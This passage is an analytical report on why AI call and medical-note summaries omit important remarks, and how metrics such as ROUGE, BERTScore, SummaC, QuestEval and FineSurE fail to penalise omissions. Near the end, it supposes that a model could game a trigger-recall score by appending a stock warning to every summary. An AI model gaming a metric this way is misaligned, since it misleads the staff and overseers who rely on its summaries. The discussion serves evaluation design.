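Coverage counts kinds of label, not individual remarks. If a customer complains about a late fee and a rude agent, and the summary mentions only the rude agent, the "complaint" label still appears in both texts, so coverage stays the same even though the summary omits one complaint.

The entity score has the same limitation, because a summary that keeps one date out of ten gets full credit for dates. The paper takes the score of 54% to mean that summaries typically omit nearly half of all named entities, but the share of individual names, dates and amounts omitted could be much higher.

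Hardship notices and disputes have no topic labels. When the borrower in the invented call says they can't make the full payment, the turn would probably count as "billing", and the summary would keep that label if it mentioned any other billing matter. Complaints do have a label, but the paper gives no separate Coverage figure for it.

BlindSpot gives each claim in a summary the urgency label of the turns it summarises, so the 93% for urgency is less reassuring than it looks. If a customer says "I need to cancel this fraudulent transaction right now!" and the summary says "Customer asked about a transaction", the claim could get the highest urgency label even though its wording is not urgent.

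An appendix to the same paper lists urgency Coverage at only 19%. Its figures for several other dimensions are also lower, such as 49% instead of 77% for topic, with no explanation. The lower figures may come from labelling the summary's own words, as one of the published prompts instructs a model to do. If so, 19% is the more relevant figure for a colleague who reads only the summary. Relying on either number would be unwise until someone explains the discrepancy.

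On average, the 20 models over-represented negative sentiment, the early part of the call and the problem the customer rang about. They under-represented rapport-building and instructions. This counts against the idea that models simply tone down unhappy calls, but it doesn't show that summaries include the customer's complaints. If 15 of a call's 300 turns are negative (5%) and 2 of the summary's 10 claims are negative (20%), the summary over-represents negative sentiment fourfold. It may still leave out most of what upset the customer, for example if both negative claims are about the main problem and the summary omits a complaint about something else.

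### A corrective prompt

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then wrote a prompt to counteract the weaknesses they had found and tested it on nine of the models. The prompt instructs models to include details from the middle and end of the call, dates and amounts, points that people repeated, and positive as well as negative sentiment. Coverage rose for all nine models, by 3.6 percentage points on average, and Claude 4 Sonnet gained the most, at 5.9 points. The Fidelity Gap narrowed for every model but one, by 0.026 on average.

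For most models, these gains came with much longer summaries. Claude 4 Sonnet's summaries more than doubled in length, from about one-seventeenth of the transcript's length to about one-seventh. GPT-4.1 gained 2.5 points with almost no change in length, which suggests that a summary can sometimes include more kinds of information without getting longer. However, an LLM judge scored all nine models lower than before.

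The prompt doesn't mention hardship, disputes or complaints, and one of the paper's examples suggests that this matters. A customer had bought a product with a leak and mismatched parts. The original summary mentions that a second unit was ready but that payment for it would wait until the first problem was resolved. The improved summary adds the customer's satisfaction with an earlier matter, the agent's empathy and the customer's thanks, but leaves out that payment was being withheld. The original would have been more useful to a colleague about to chase that payment.

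This is one example, and the researchers did not count such losses. Still, asking for a balanced summary is different from asking for the remarks that create duties. A 3.6-point gain in average Coverage could come entirely from greetings, phone numbers and expressions of sympathy.

### Omissions in chats and meetings

Omission was already a problem for models that preceded today's chatbots, such as BART and T5. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) collected such models' summaries of conversations from five datasets. One dataset, TweetSumm, consists of customer service exchanges on Twitter. Each conversation came with a human-written reference summary. Software identified the turns that the reference drew on and checked whether the AI summary had left out any key words from those turns. Annotators accepted about 95% of the results in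 a sample.

Even the better models omitted something in at least 70% of their summaries, and in almost 90% of those for TweetSumm and for a set of meetings. These rates are weak evidence about current models. They also depend on a strict test, which counted an omission when a summary said "friend" and the reference said "friend who is a psychologist". But the test did not count a missing passing complaint as an omission if the person who wrote the reference had left it out too.

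Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, asked people to look for errors in 200 AI summaries of meetings. About 81% of the summaries left out a relevant topic altogether. The meetings averaged about 9,000 words, and the models could write no more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The researchers included some weaker models to get examples of severe mistakes, so the 81% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

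A more recent study, *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), used much shorter conversations. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, summarised 192 chats of 4 to 20 turns between a person and an AI assistant. The prompt asked for all necessary details, but annotators found that 30% of the summaries left out at least one whole turn, not counting greetings. These summaries typically missed one turn. That would be a minor flaw in a casual chat, but the missing turn could be the one in which a customer gives a hardship notice.

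### Evidence from medical notes

Medicine has better evidence on omissions that matter, because experts can list in advance what a doctor's note should contain. AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the note for the doctor to review, also work much like contact centre summary tools.

For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues wrote scripts from 11 real appointments. Junior doctors read them aloud with a researcher who played the patient, while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted notes. The doctors then found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

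In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated appointments to five digital scribes. Omissions made up 76% of the errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up 86% of the errors in a 2024 study by Kernberg and colleagues, who gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe.

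These percentages measure the share of a scribe's errors that are omissions, not the share of facts it leaves out. A scribe whose only error is an omission has an omission share of 100%, even if it kept everything else. The figures from Anderson and colleagues let us calculate the share of key facts left out, because two experts had already listed those facts for each case. The five scribes left out 13% to 34% of them, about 20% on average. Two scribes omitted a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

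Omissions made up 23% of the errors reported in the largest of these audits, far below the 54% to 86% in the earlier studies. Fox and colleagues, led by a researcher at the AI evaluation company Composo, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, most of them in August 2026. A model searched the 565 notes for possible errors, and two models from different developers then tried to refute the 5,898 most important candidates. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 reported errors, and 31% of the notes contained at least one.

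The difference doesn't show that these scribes omit less. The reviewing models had instructions to reject a finding if they could defend the note at all, and leaving something out is usually easier to defend than making something up. Only 6% of the possible omissions survived this review, compared with 25% of the possible fabrications. When the researchers had one of the models review a sample of the same findings again under a more lenient instruction, it accepted 79% of them, up from 9% under the strict instruction.

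The reviewing models could also reject an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejections the researchers examined. This rule matters when counting omissions in call summaries, because a fact in the wrong place may be no use to a colleague who reads only the action list, as with the NatWest sample.

Estimates vary less when studies count affected notes instead of individual errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified omission in 15% of notes. They compare this with 18% in the pilot that *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes, where physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. The methods differ so much that the similar results may be partly due to chance. Physicians who check their own notes can also miss an omission because they have forgotten the detail.

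### What carries over to customer calls

The medical studies show that commercial products, including recent ones, omit facts that experts consider necessary. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products deleted words or omitted content at least once. Contact centre software relies on similar technology, so it very likely omits content sometimes too.

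The rates for medical notes don't carry over to call summaries, where they could be too high or too low. Doctors usually ask about allergies and medication, and a medical note has a standard place for the answers. A borrower may mention depression without being asked, in a call about something else, to an agent whose summary has no heading for it. The notes in Anderson and colleagues' study also averaged 444 words, while NatWest's summaries are 100 to 150 words for most calls. Both differences suggest that call summaries could leave out more.

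However, a medical note has to include dozens of facts, whereas a lender needs to preserve only a few kinds of remark, such as complaints, disputes and hardship notices, and can name them in the prompt. None of these studies tested a prompt that does this, so a company that uses one might do much better.

An example from Fox and colleagues also shows that an omission's importance depends on the reader. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient not to go to work until the problem was sorted out, but the note's plan left this out. The audit has 16 findings about absence from work and sick notes, and the reviewing models rated only 3 highly important. A lender might consider such an omission more important, because absence from work could be the reason a borrower can't pay.

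### Length and templates

Summary length may be one reason for omissions. In BlindSpot, the more a model condensed the transcripts, the lower its Coverage tended to be (a correlation of −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and the larger its Fidelity Gap (0.72). But this compares different models, which vary in much more than length. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote the longest summaries relative to the transcripts and still had below-average Coverage.

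Anderson and colleagues' results have a similar problem. The scribe with the shortest notes, at 271 words on average, omitted 34% of the key facts. The others wrote 446 to 516 words and omitted 13% to 19%. However, the first scribe was also the only free product, so it may have omitted more because of its lower quality.

A fairer test compares long and short notes from the same product. One of the scribes in Fox and colleagues' audit wrote two notes for each consultation, one from a detailed template and one from a short template. The two kinds of note averaged almost the same number of verified failures, 0.45 and 0.46. This result doesn't support the idea that length explains everything, but the count includes failures of every kind, so length could still affect omissions.

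The invented call doesn't need a long summary either. "Off work with depression. Cannot pay in full this month or next. Blames late fee on missed callback. Disputes one card payment" takes 22 words. A 100-word summary could easily fit all of that and the date change. Although a word limit forces the model to leave out some details, something else determines which ones it leaves out.

The note template may cause some omissions. The same scribe often left out the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. One note included advice for gastroenteritis but didn't mention gastroenteritis. Such omissions accounted for 53 findings across 22 consultations. They occurred with both of the product's templates, and the other two products showed no similar cluster, so Fox and colleagues attribute them to the product's note format.

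A contact centre template could do the same to trigger statements. Barclays' summaries include the reason for the call, the actions taken and the next steps. In the invented call, the date change fits under all three. The borrower's depression isn't why they rang, the agent did nothing about it, and nobody agreed a next step for it, so a model could fill in each heading correctly and leave the depression out. This is an inference from how such templates work, and nobody seems to have tested it on customer calls.

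### Where and how the customer says it

Studies disagree about where in a conversation omissions occur. The models in BlindSpot favoured the early part of the call. Ramnath and colleagues found that summaries most often missed turns in the middle of a chat, whereas Zou and colleagues found omissions throughout the conversation. BlindSpot's 98% Coverage for position doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the average call had 317 turns, or about 63 in each fifth, and a fifth counted as covered if the summary included a single claim from it.

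An apparent bias towards the start of a call may also reflect what customers say there. They usually start with their reason for calling and mention other things later, so a model that concentrates on the main request would seem to favour the beginning even if position itself had no effect. A researcher could separate the two explanations by moving the same hardship notice to different points in the same call and checking whether the summary still includes it.

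In BlindSpot, turn length had the smallest Fidelity Gap of all 15 dimensions, so the paper offers little evidence that summaries neglect short turns. But most short turns in a call are remarks like "okay" and "yes, that's my address". The average gap can be small even if the model keeps a few of those and omits "I can't pay".

Repetition had one of the lowest Coverage scores, at 62%. When a model merges several similar remarks into one, the summary usually keeps the fact, but it no longer shows that the customer had to keep repeating it. Sumit explained his circumstances four times in one day. "Customer explained his circumstances" would be an accurate summary, but it would leave out a good reason to complain.

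There is very little evidence on how AI summaries handle indirect phrasing, such as "things are a bit tight until I'm back at work". When such a remark is missing from a summary, a company could check whether the model misinterpreted it or merely left it out by asking the model whether the customer mentioned any difficulty with payments. If the answer is yes, the model needs better instructions about what to include.

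### Errors in the transcript

The speech recognition in Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' study had a word error rate of 11.2%, or about 11 wrong, missing or extra words for every 100 spoken. At that rate, a 1,100-word transcript would contain roughly 120 errors. Most would be harmless, but losing the "never" from the borrower's dispute would matter. BlindSpot treats the transcript as the source, so its scores don't count anything that speech recognition had already lost.

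Only some transcript errors reach the summary. Anderson and colleagues compared four scribes' transcripts with professional ones and found an average of 14 errors per appointment that could have affected the note, of which about a fifth did. The researchers suggest that the language model may partly make up for mistakes in the transcript. Some errors may also concern details that the note would have left out anyway.

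AI scribes may be more likely to repeat errors in the patient's words than in the clinician's. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes in simulated appointments where an interpreter made deliberate mistakes. One scribe repeated mistakes in the patient's words in 8 out of 10 cases, and the other in all 10. For mistakes in the clinician's words, the figures were 3 and 2 out of 10. The sample was small and the errors were human, so the results can only suggest what happens with speech recognition errors. But trigger statements are the customer's words, and if the agent never responds to a remark, the model has no second chance to pick it up.

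Speech recognition may also work worse for some customers than for others. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* warns that transcription errors could make notes less faithful for under-represented groups of speakers. An average error rate can hide this gap. If the rate is 10% for nine in ten callers and 22% for the rest, the average is 11.2%.

The language model can also introduce differences between groups. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined life-story interviews summarized by three small open models and found shifts in themes that varied with the speaker's race and gender. Many of the shifts were small, and a life-story interview is very different from a call to a lender. To check whether its own summaries treat customers equally, a lender would have to compare trigger recall between groups, starting from the audio rather than the transcript.

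## Why can an accurate summary score well and still lose a complaint?

Checking every summary by hand is expensive, so researchers and companies often use automatic scores. Nearly all of these are averages. Some measure precision, the share of the summary's contents that is correct. Others measure recall, the share of a list of expected contents that the summary includes. A missing complaint can't lower precision because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, an omission leaves no text to check. It lowers recall only if the complaint is on the list.

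The table scores the three summaries of the invented call in three ways.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (correct statements ÷ all statements in the summary) | 3/3 = 100% | 16/16 = 100% | 6/7 = 86% |
| Fact coverage (correct facts in the summary ÷ facts in the call) | 3/20 = 15% | 16/20 = 80% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Trigger recall (triggers in the summary ÷ triggers in the call) | 0/4 = 0% | 0/4 = 0% | 4/4 = 100% |

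Summary C ranks last on faithfulness, and B ranks first on fact coverage. Averaging the two scores doesn't favor C, the only summary with any of the triggers, since B gets 90% and A and C both get about 58%.

Asking people which summary they prefer might not help either. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, found that when people rated summaries without a model answer for comparison, their ratings mostly followed general preferences that had little to do with the source text. Those preferences favoured longer summaries, which would give B an advantage.

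### Comparing a summary with a reference

The oldest scores still in common use compare the AI summary with a reference, which is a summary of the same text that a person wrote. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced several of these, which count shared words, word sequences and word pairs. The basic version is:

ROUGE-N = (number of *N*-word sequences in the reference that also appear in the summary) ÷ (number of *N*-word sequences in the reference)

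ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. All three measure recall, but researchers often report F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference is "Payment date moved from the 3rd to the 24th". An AI summary with exactly those nine words gets a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 100%. A second summary adds "Cannot pay in full this month". Its recall is still 100%, but only 9 of its 15 words are in the reference, so its precision is 60% and its F1 is 75%. The added hardship notice lowers the score because the reference lacks it.

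If the reference does include the notice, a summary without it scores 60% for recall. But a summary that words the notice as "Unable to afford the whole instalment until August" also scores 60%, because that wording adds no words that match the reference. A summary with "Can pay in full this month" scores 93%, although it reverses the meaning.

BERTScore was an attempt to solve the wording problem. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". Some scores that count matching words prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and compares those instead:

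BERTScore recall = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ max similarity(*x*, *y*)

Here *n* is the number of words in the reference. For each reference word *x*, the formula finds the most similar word *y* in the summary, then averages the similarities. Precision is calculated the same way, except that each summary word is matched to the most similar word in the reference.

An optional setting gives rare words more weight, so "depression" would count for more than "payment". "Paperless" probably would too, because the weight depends on how rare a word is, not on whether it obliges the lender to act.

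Similarity is also a poor guide to accuracy. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared BERTScore with people's judgements of faithfulness on 2,246 news summaries and found almost no correlation (0.008). *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested an embedding model that represents a whole text as one list of numbers. Each of the 8,327 texts in the test had two variants, a near-copy with a wrong fact and an accurate rewrite in a different style. The model placed the near-copy closer to the original 99.58% of the time. The rewrites were much longer than the originals, which explains some of this, and BERTScore compares individual words instead of whole texts. But lenders should still be wary of any score that could treat "moved to the 27th" as almost the same as "moved to the 24th".

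For omissions, the bigger problem is the reference itself. If its writer kept only facts 1 to 3 of the invented call, A and B each contain all three and C contains two. If its writer also kept the four triggers, C moves from last place to first, because it contains 6 of the 7 facts and A and B each contain 3.

A company might use its agents' old notes as references because it already has thousands of them, but those notes could have the same gaps. Several agents failed to recognise Sumit's hardship notices. If their notes had been the references, a summary that mentioned the notices would have lost points for precision.

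Both scores still appear in recent work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formulas for both, and *COMPASS* (2026), which describes a framework for AI agents, uses BERTScore. They are cheap to run and give the same result every time, so they can help detect when a software update has changed the summaries. But they can't show that the summaries contain what a lender needs.

### Checking only what is in the summary

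A second group of scores compares the summary directly with its source, without a reference summary. Most of these scores check whether the source supports what the summary says, so they can miss a complaint that the summary leaves out.

SummaC does this with entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, split the source and summary into sentences, and a model estimates for every pair how likely the source sentence is to entail the summary sentence. The simpler of their two versions keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results:

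SummaC = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ max *E*(*i*, *j*)

*N* is the number of sentences in the summary, and *E*(*i*, *j*) is the estimated probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*. In the paper's example, the highest probabilities for three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is their average, 0.67. The third sentence is false, and deleting it raises the score to 0.985.

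Deleting any sentence with a below-average score raises the summary's average. That is the right result if the sentence is false, but it also happens if the sentence is true. The sentence about the borrower's complaint could easily score below average, because the missed callback and the late fee may come up in different parts of the call, and SummaC compares each summary sentence with one source sentence at a time. If three sentences about the date change score 0.98 each and the complaint scores 0.70, the summary gets 0.91, and deleting the complaint raises that to 0.98.

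AlignScore allows for more context. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains that it compares each summary sentence with chunks of about 350 tokens (roughly 260 words), takes the best match and averages over the summary's sentences. The complaint might score better this way, but there is still no penalty for leaving it out.

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes software that checks a summary by generating questions from it. In the paper's example, the Knicks beat the Rockets in the source but the Bucks in the summary. The software picks "the Bucks" from the summary, generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", answers it from the source and compares the two answers. For summary A, it might generate a question about the new payment date and find "the 24th" in both texts. It would never generate a question about why the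 borrower is off work, because nothing in the summary would prompt one.

The same paper strictly separates accuracy from completeness. One dataset in the benchmark originally had summaries with omission errors labelled as inconsistent with their sources. Fabbri and colleagues relabelled them as consistent because most were accurate extracts. This was reasonable for a test of accuracy, but a score that penalised those omissions would do worse on the benchmark.

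FActScore breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information:

FActScore = (number of atomic facts in the text that a trusted source supports) ÷ (number of atomic facts in the text)

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed *FActScore* for biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia. They state that it measures precision, not recall, and that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts. They also assume that every fact is equally important. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps that assumption.

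If these tools work as intended, all of them should give A and B full or nearly full marks. C can't score that high because of the wrong date.

Current language models can do much of this checking, but some older tools are still useful. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested AlignScore alongside newer models for checking medical summaries. AlignScore needed to flag more sentences to reach the same safety target, but a hospital can run it on its own computers, so patient data doesn't have to leave the building. A bank might also value keeping customer data in-house.

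A better model will make fewer mistakes when it checks the statements in a summary, but the score will still measure precision, which doesn't count omissions. A general quality score from an LLM judge may not count them either. In BlindSpot, the judge gave lower scores to summaries with higher Coverage.

### Starting from the source

QuestEval combines both directions. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, generate one set of questions from the summary to measure precision and another from the source to measure recall. The recall formula is:

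QuestEval recall = Σ (*W* × *A*) ÷ Σ *W*

*W* is the weight of each question, and *A* is the estimated probability that the summary contains an answer. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

Suppose the software generates three questions from the invented call. Two are about the date change and have a weight of 0.9 each. The third is about the cause of the late fee and has a weight of 0.1. If summary A answers the first two with certainty but doesn't answer the third at all, its recall is 1.8 ÷ 1.9, or 95%. If the late fee question also had a weight of 0.9, recall would be 67%.

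The weights make a big difference, and QuestEval learns them from existing summaries. In training, a question about a news article counts as important if the article's published summary answers it. If a lender trained QuestEval on old call notes that left out complaints, it would learn to give questions about complaints low weight.

Scialom and colleagues recognise that importance depends on the reader. For example, a buyer and a seller may want different information from the same contract. Their software lets users supply their own weights, so a lender could give trigger statements the highest weight. In their tests, learned weights only slightly improved the correlation with people's ratings of relevance, from 0.375 to 0.392. But those ratings were for news summaries, where losing one fact rarely has legal consequences.

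A lender would also have to change how the software chooses its questions. It builds them around nouns and names, and "I can't pay" has neither. From "I never made that payment", it could build a question whose answer is "payment", but the important word is "never". The recall score also counts a question as answered even if the summary gives the wrong answer. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a paper on summarising texts in less widely used languages, still describes QuestEval's recall as a way to measure whether a summary contains the most important information. For customer calls, whether recall measures this depends on the questions and their weights.

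### Measuring completeness

Other methods try to measure completeness by listing facts and checking which ones the summary contains. The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, uses several reference summaries of the same text. Each fact gets one point for every reference that includes it. The score is the summary's total points divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of facts.

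Suppose five people summarise the invented call. All five mention the request to change the date, all five give the new date, four mention when it takes effect, and one mentions the complaint. Each fact earns one point for every person who included it, so the complaint is worth only one point. Summary A contains the first three facts and gets 14 points, the most any three facts could earn, so it scores 100%. The method uses agreement among the writers to measure importance, which works well for news but less well when most people don't recognise what matters.

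Liu and colleagues simplified this approach with atomic content units, which are single facts from one reference summary. Annotators only have to decide whether each fact appears in the AI summary:

Content unit score = (number of the reference's facts that appear in the summary) ÷ (number of facts in the reference)

This makes the annotators' job easier. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 for crowd workers in two earlier datasets. But that figure measures agreement on whether a fact was present, not on whether the reference contained the right facts.

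FineSurE has a language model do the matching and calculates three scores:

- Faithfulness = (summary sentences without factual errors) ÷ (all summary sentences)
- Completeness = (key facts that appear in the summary) ÷ (all key facts)
- Conciseness = (summary sentences that contain a key fact) ÷ (all summary sentences)

Ideally, people write the key facts. On news summaries, FineSurE's completeness scores correlated at 0.69 with human annotators' scores when people wrote the key facts, and at 0.57 when GPT-4 wrote them. The correlations for ROUGE-1 and BERTScore were 0.48 and 0.46. But the human scores were based on the human-written key facts, so these results mainly show that a model can match facts to summaries, not that it can choose the right facts.

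Song and colleagues say that people are best placed to choose key facts because they understand their field's priorities. If nobody supplies a list, FineSurE can derive one from a reference summary, which brings back the earlier problem. A lender's obvious solution is a list that includes every trigger statement in the call. If the key facts were facts 1 to 3 and the four triggers, FineSurE would rank C first for completeness, with 6 out of 7.

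### One grave loss among many trivial facts

Even with a perfect list of facts, a score that counts each fact equally doesn't reflect which ones are missing. A summary with 19 of the 20 facts scores 95% whether it omits the declined survey or the hardship notice. Each omission also affects the score less as the list gets longer. In a call with 100 facts, omitting the hardship notice would lower the score by one percentage point.

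*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by weighting omissions from medical notes. A language model lists the facts in a doctor-patient conversation, finds those missing from the note and rates how much each could affect the diagnosis. A critical omission gets a penalty of 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.

A second penalty allows for facts that support each other. If a fact is one of four that all point to the same underlying process, such as inflammation, losing it gets a penalty of 1/4. If it is the only one, the penalty is 1. The final score uses the larger of the two penalties for each omission:

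MED-OMIT = Σ max(importance penalty, uniqueness penalty)

A note about a patient with fatigue, for example, left out five facts. The penalty was 1 for omitting her low haemoglobin, 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 each for a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing problems. The low haemoglobin accounts for more than half of the total of 1.8, but would be one of five omissions in a simple count. The researchers note that even the trip to Vermont could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

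Three doctors reviewed 330 facts and agreed with the model 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89% of the time on how important it was. They saw the model's answers to most of the questions before giving their own, which may have increased the agreement. Still, the weighted score measured something that the older scores, ROUGE and BERTScore, didn't. For GPT-4's notes, neither older score correlated significantly with the number or weight of omissions. For the weaker GPT-3.5, there was a modest correlation, so the older scores were less informative for the better notes.

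These weights would improve the ranking of the three summaries of the invented call. If the four triggers are critical, everything else counts as "other" and we ignore the uniqueness penalty, the penalties are 5.3 for A, 4.0 for B and 1.4 for C, and lower is better. But a fourth summary, D, with every fact except the hardship notice would get a penalty of only 1.0 and beat C. C leaves out 13 harmless facts and gets one date wrong, and at 0.1 each those 14 errors add up to more than the penalty for omitting a hardship notice.

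Reducing the weight of harmless facts to 0.01 would put C ahead again, but a long enough call would bring the problem back unless the weight were zero.

Averages can also hide losses across a set of summaries. Bedi and colleagues built a tool that shows doctors the parts of the source that a summary probably left out. On average, the tool missed about one omission in ten, which met its target of at most 15%. At that rate, it would miss an average of about five omissions in a long document with 50. The researchers chose an average because missing one sentence of a long note shouldn't count as a complete failure. That is sensible if the sentences are roughly equal in importance, but a lender can't assume they are, because the missing sentence could be the hardship notice.

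### Scoring the triggers themselves

Trigger recall gives every harmless fact a weight of zero. For a set of calls, it is:

Trigger recall = Σ *k* ÷ Σ *n*

*n* is the number of trigger statements in a call, and *k* is the number of those that a reader can recognise in the call's summary. The number of summaries that lose at least one trigger is also worth counting. If each trigger independently has a 90% chance of being kept, the summary of a call with four triggers has a 34% chance of losing at least one.

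Trigger recall still treats all triggers as equal. Suppose a set of calls contains 90 complaints and 10 hardship notices, and the summaries keep every complaint but lose every hardship notice. Trigger recall is 90%, which sounds respectable for a system that never preserves a hardship notice. A severity-weighted version makes the failure more obvious:

Severity-weighted miss rate = Σ (*w* × *m*) ÷ Σ *w*

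*w* is the weight of each trigger, and *m* is 1 if the summary loses the trigger and 0 if it keeps it. If a hardship notice has a weight of 5 and a complaint has a weight of 1, the miss rate rises from 10% to 36% (50 ÷ 140).

Choosing those weights is partly a moral decision. A company that based them on its own legal exposure would give a high weight to hardship notices in Australia, where they come with a deadline and a civil penalty. In the UK, it might give a low weight to a customer's illness because it triggers no deadline, even though omitting it could harm the customer more than losing a complaint about a small fee. Customers would probably choose different weights, and so would regulators. Someone who has lost their savings to a fraudulent payment would surely put the dispute first.

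The company should therefore set the weights before it sees the results, and publish the miss rate for each type of trigger alongside the weighted figure. In the example, reporting that the system missed 0% of complaints and 100% of hardship notices is more useful than reporting either 10% or 36%, and readers can understand it without agreeing on any weights. The weighted figure is mainly useful for choosing between two systems when one loses more complaints and the other loses more disputes.

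### Why not copy the whole transcript?

One objection is that copying the whole transcript would give perfect trigger recall, faithfulness and fact coverage, but the result would be useless to a colleague who has 30 seconds to read it.

A length limit is the easiest way to stop a summary from achieving high recall by including everything. NatWest's word limits, for example, would rule out a full transcript before anyone calculated its recall. Within the limit, including one more trigger leaves fewer words for something else, a trade-off the lender wants.

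Liu and colleagues use a gradual penalty instead. They multiply the content unit score by:

Length penalty = *e*^min(0, (1 − *s* ÷ *r*) ÷ *α*)

*s* and *r* are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and *e* is about 2.718. *α* controls how strict the penalty is, and Liu and colleagues choose it so that the final score no longer depends on length. A summary no longer than the reference keeps its full score, because its multiplier is 1. If the reference has 100 words and *α* is 2, a 1,100-word transcript scored as a summary keeps less than 1% of its score.

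But the length penalty also applies to useful words. If the reference summary mentions no triggers and the AI summary is 22 words longer because it describes them, the AI summary loses about 10% of its score. A fixed length limit seems better for customer calls, because the model can use all the space up to the limit without losing points.

Even with a length limit, a model could end every summary with "Customer may be complaining, disputing a charge, in hardship or unwell". That takes 11 words, and a generous marker might accept it as a mention of all four triggers. To catch this, the company also needs to test calls without any triggers and count how many of their summaries would lead a colleague to take an unnecessary action, which is equivalent to a false alarm rate. If 950 out of 1,000 calls contain no trigger, the stock warning would send staff to follow up 950 problems that don't exist,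 and they would soon learn to ignore it.

Faithfulness is still necessary for the same reason. The stock warning would be a commission error in those 950 summaries, and so is the wrong date in summary C. A lender would want C's triggers with the correct date, so it would need to require high trigger recall and high faithfulness separately. Averaging the two scores would allow a correct payment date to offset an omitted hardship notice.

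## Can a language model notice what a summary leaves out?

Calculating trigger recall requires finding the trigger statements that a summary left out. A company that summarises thousands of calls a month can't have people reread them all, so it might ask an LLM judge to compare each summary with its transcript and report important omissions. In most tests, models have been much worse at this than at spotting invented or altered content. They do better if they first list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the summary, but in the most detailed test they still missed most omissions.

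### Missing lines in poems and code

The simplest test, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), does not use summaries. It gave 14 models two versions of the same text, one complete and one without about a tenth of its lines, and the models had to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software code. A short conventional program could have found every deletion.

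Gemini 2.5 Flash got the highest average F1 score, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. Scores varied widely by type of material. Gemini scored 95% on numbers and 87% on poems, but only 31% on code. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone trying to find one lost remark.

The researchers then added lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

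Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. Unlike an added line, a deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. When the researchers put the words "missing line" in each gap, the average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini.

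This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also tells the model where to look. The comparison with added text isn't quite fair, since a sentence from Harry Potter stands out in an old poem. Nobody can add such markers to a summary without already knowing what was missing.

These scores date from 2025, and newer models may do better. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on some newer models, using contracts, code and maths problems. GPT-5.2 did best in most settings. Stray spaces inside words, like those in a badly scanned letter, generally lowered the scores. There seem to be no published results for the strongest models of late 2026. In June, the website for the original test, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked only the original 14 models.

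Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model can notice what a call summary leaves out, because there it has to recognise reworded facts and decide which omissions matter.

### Notes with a known gap

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this harder task on medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They are the same team at Composo whose audit of three AI scribes found omissions in 15% of notes. Composo sells evaluation tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and that a better method exists. The team has released its test notes, prompts and most of its results, so others can check the work.

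To find out whether a judge can spot an omission, you need notes in which you know exactly what is missing. Public collections of practice consultations come with notes by clinicians, but these turned out to be unreliable. A model compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found material discrepancies in every one, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. The researchers therefore built their own test notes:

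1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list.
2. A model corrected the clinician's note until it agreed with the transcript and the list. The result was the "clean" note.
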